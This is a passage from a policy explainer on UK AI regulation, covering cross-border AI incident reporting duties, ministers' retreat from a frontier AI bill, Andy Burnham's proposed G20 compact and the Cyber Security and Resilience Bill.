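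If attackers exploited a flaw in the agent at an NHS trust, and the developer also sold the agent in the EU, the developer would probably have to tell European authorities within 24 hours, but it would have no general duty to tell British authorities.

Ministers could fix that by requiring a developer that reports an AI incident under EU or Californian law to copy the report to the NCSC if regulated organisations in the UK use the same model or product. The developer would already have written the report, so the duty would add little extra work and give it little reason to delay a British release. However, the UK would receive reports only of incidents that met the foreign laws' high thresholds, and it would still not hear about the first version of the hospital incident from the developer. It would also lose the Californian reports if Congress overrode SB 53.

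### Does the government still plan an AI bill?

In the July 2024 King's Speech, the government announced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and also promised to seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful AI models. More than two years later, there is no bill on those developers, and ministers have moved away from the idea.

As recently as September 2026, the UK government had not ruled out further AI regulation. A government spokesperson said that ministers should not assume the existing framework "will always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). In a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, Narayan (2026) wrote that "the full range of potential interventions" remained under consideration.

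By the Labour conference, Narayan was saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports his two reasons: Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model here. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that this overstated the law, because copyright owners generally have to sue and infringement is unlikely to be a crime. Copyright is also a poor substitute for a safety law in the hospital's case, because the developer trained its model in America and a British court could do little about that.

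On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further and rejected a new law on frontier AI. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he thought Britain could lose access to the best models if it passed such a law, and that a legal duty to test them before release would be counter-productive. Officials also feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes Reynolds as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away.

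His argument is fairly strong against compulsory testing but much weaker against incident reporting. California and the EU both passed reporting duties on their own, and the large American developers still sell their models in both places. Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, wants to create some of the same duties through an international agreement. On 30 November he told MPs that he would seek a compact on AI during the UK's presidency of the G20 in 2027, as Self (2026) reports in *Burnham*. Under its principles, developers would report incidents quickly, and independent experts would be able to check how they manage risks. An agreement that included the US would address Reynolds's worry about losing access. But the US government would have to consent, and in September it had asked developers to withhold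 models from British testers. A compact would also not bind companies until countries wrote it into their own laws.

The government is still using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill for new commitments. After an AI-enabled attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, it promised to amend the Bill to require ministers to review whether its rules should cover government services. A separate AI bill therefore looks unlikely soon, although ministers could reconsider if the G20 talks fail or a serious incident occurs.

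Waiting for clearer evidence risks legislating too late. The AI Security Institute warned in its letter to Burnham that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration in AI might appear only once it was "already under way". The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill has spent more than a year in Parliament, and an AI bill that ministers began drafting once the evidence was clear could easily take as long.
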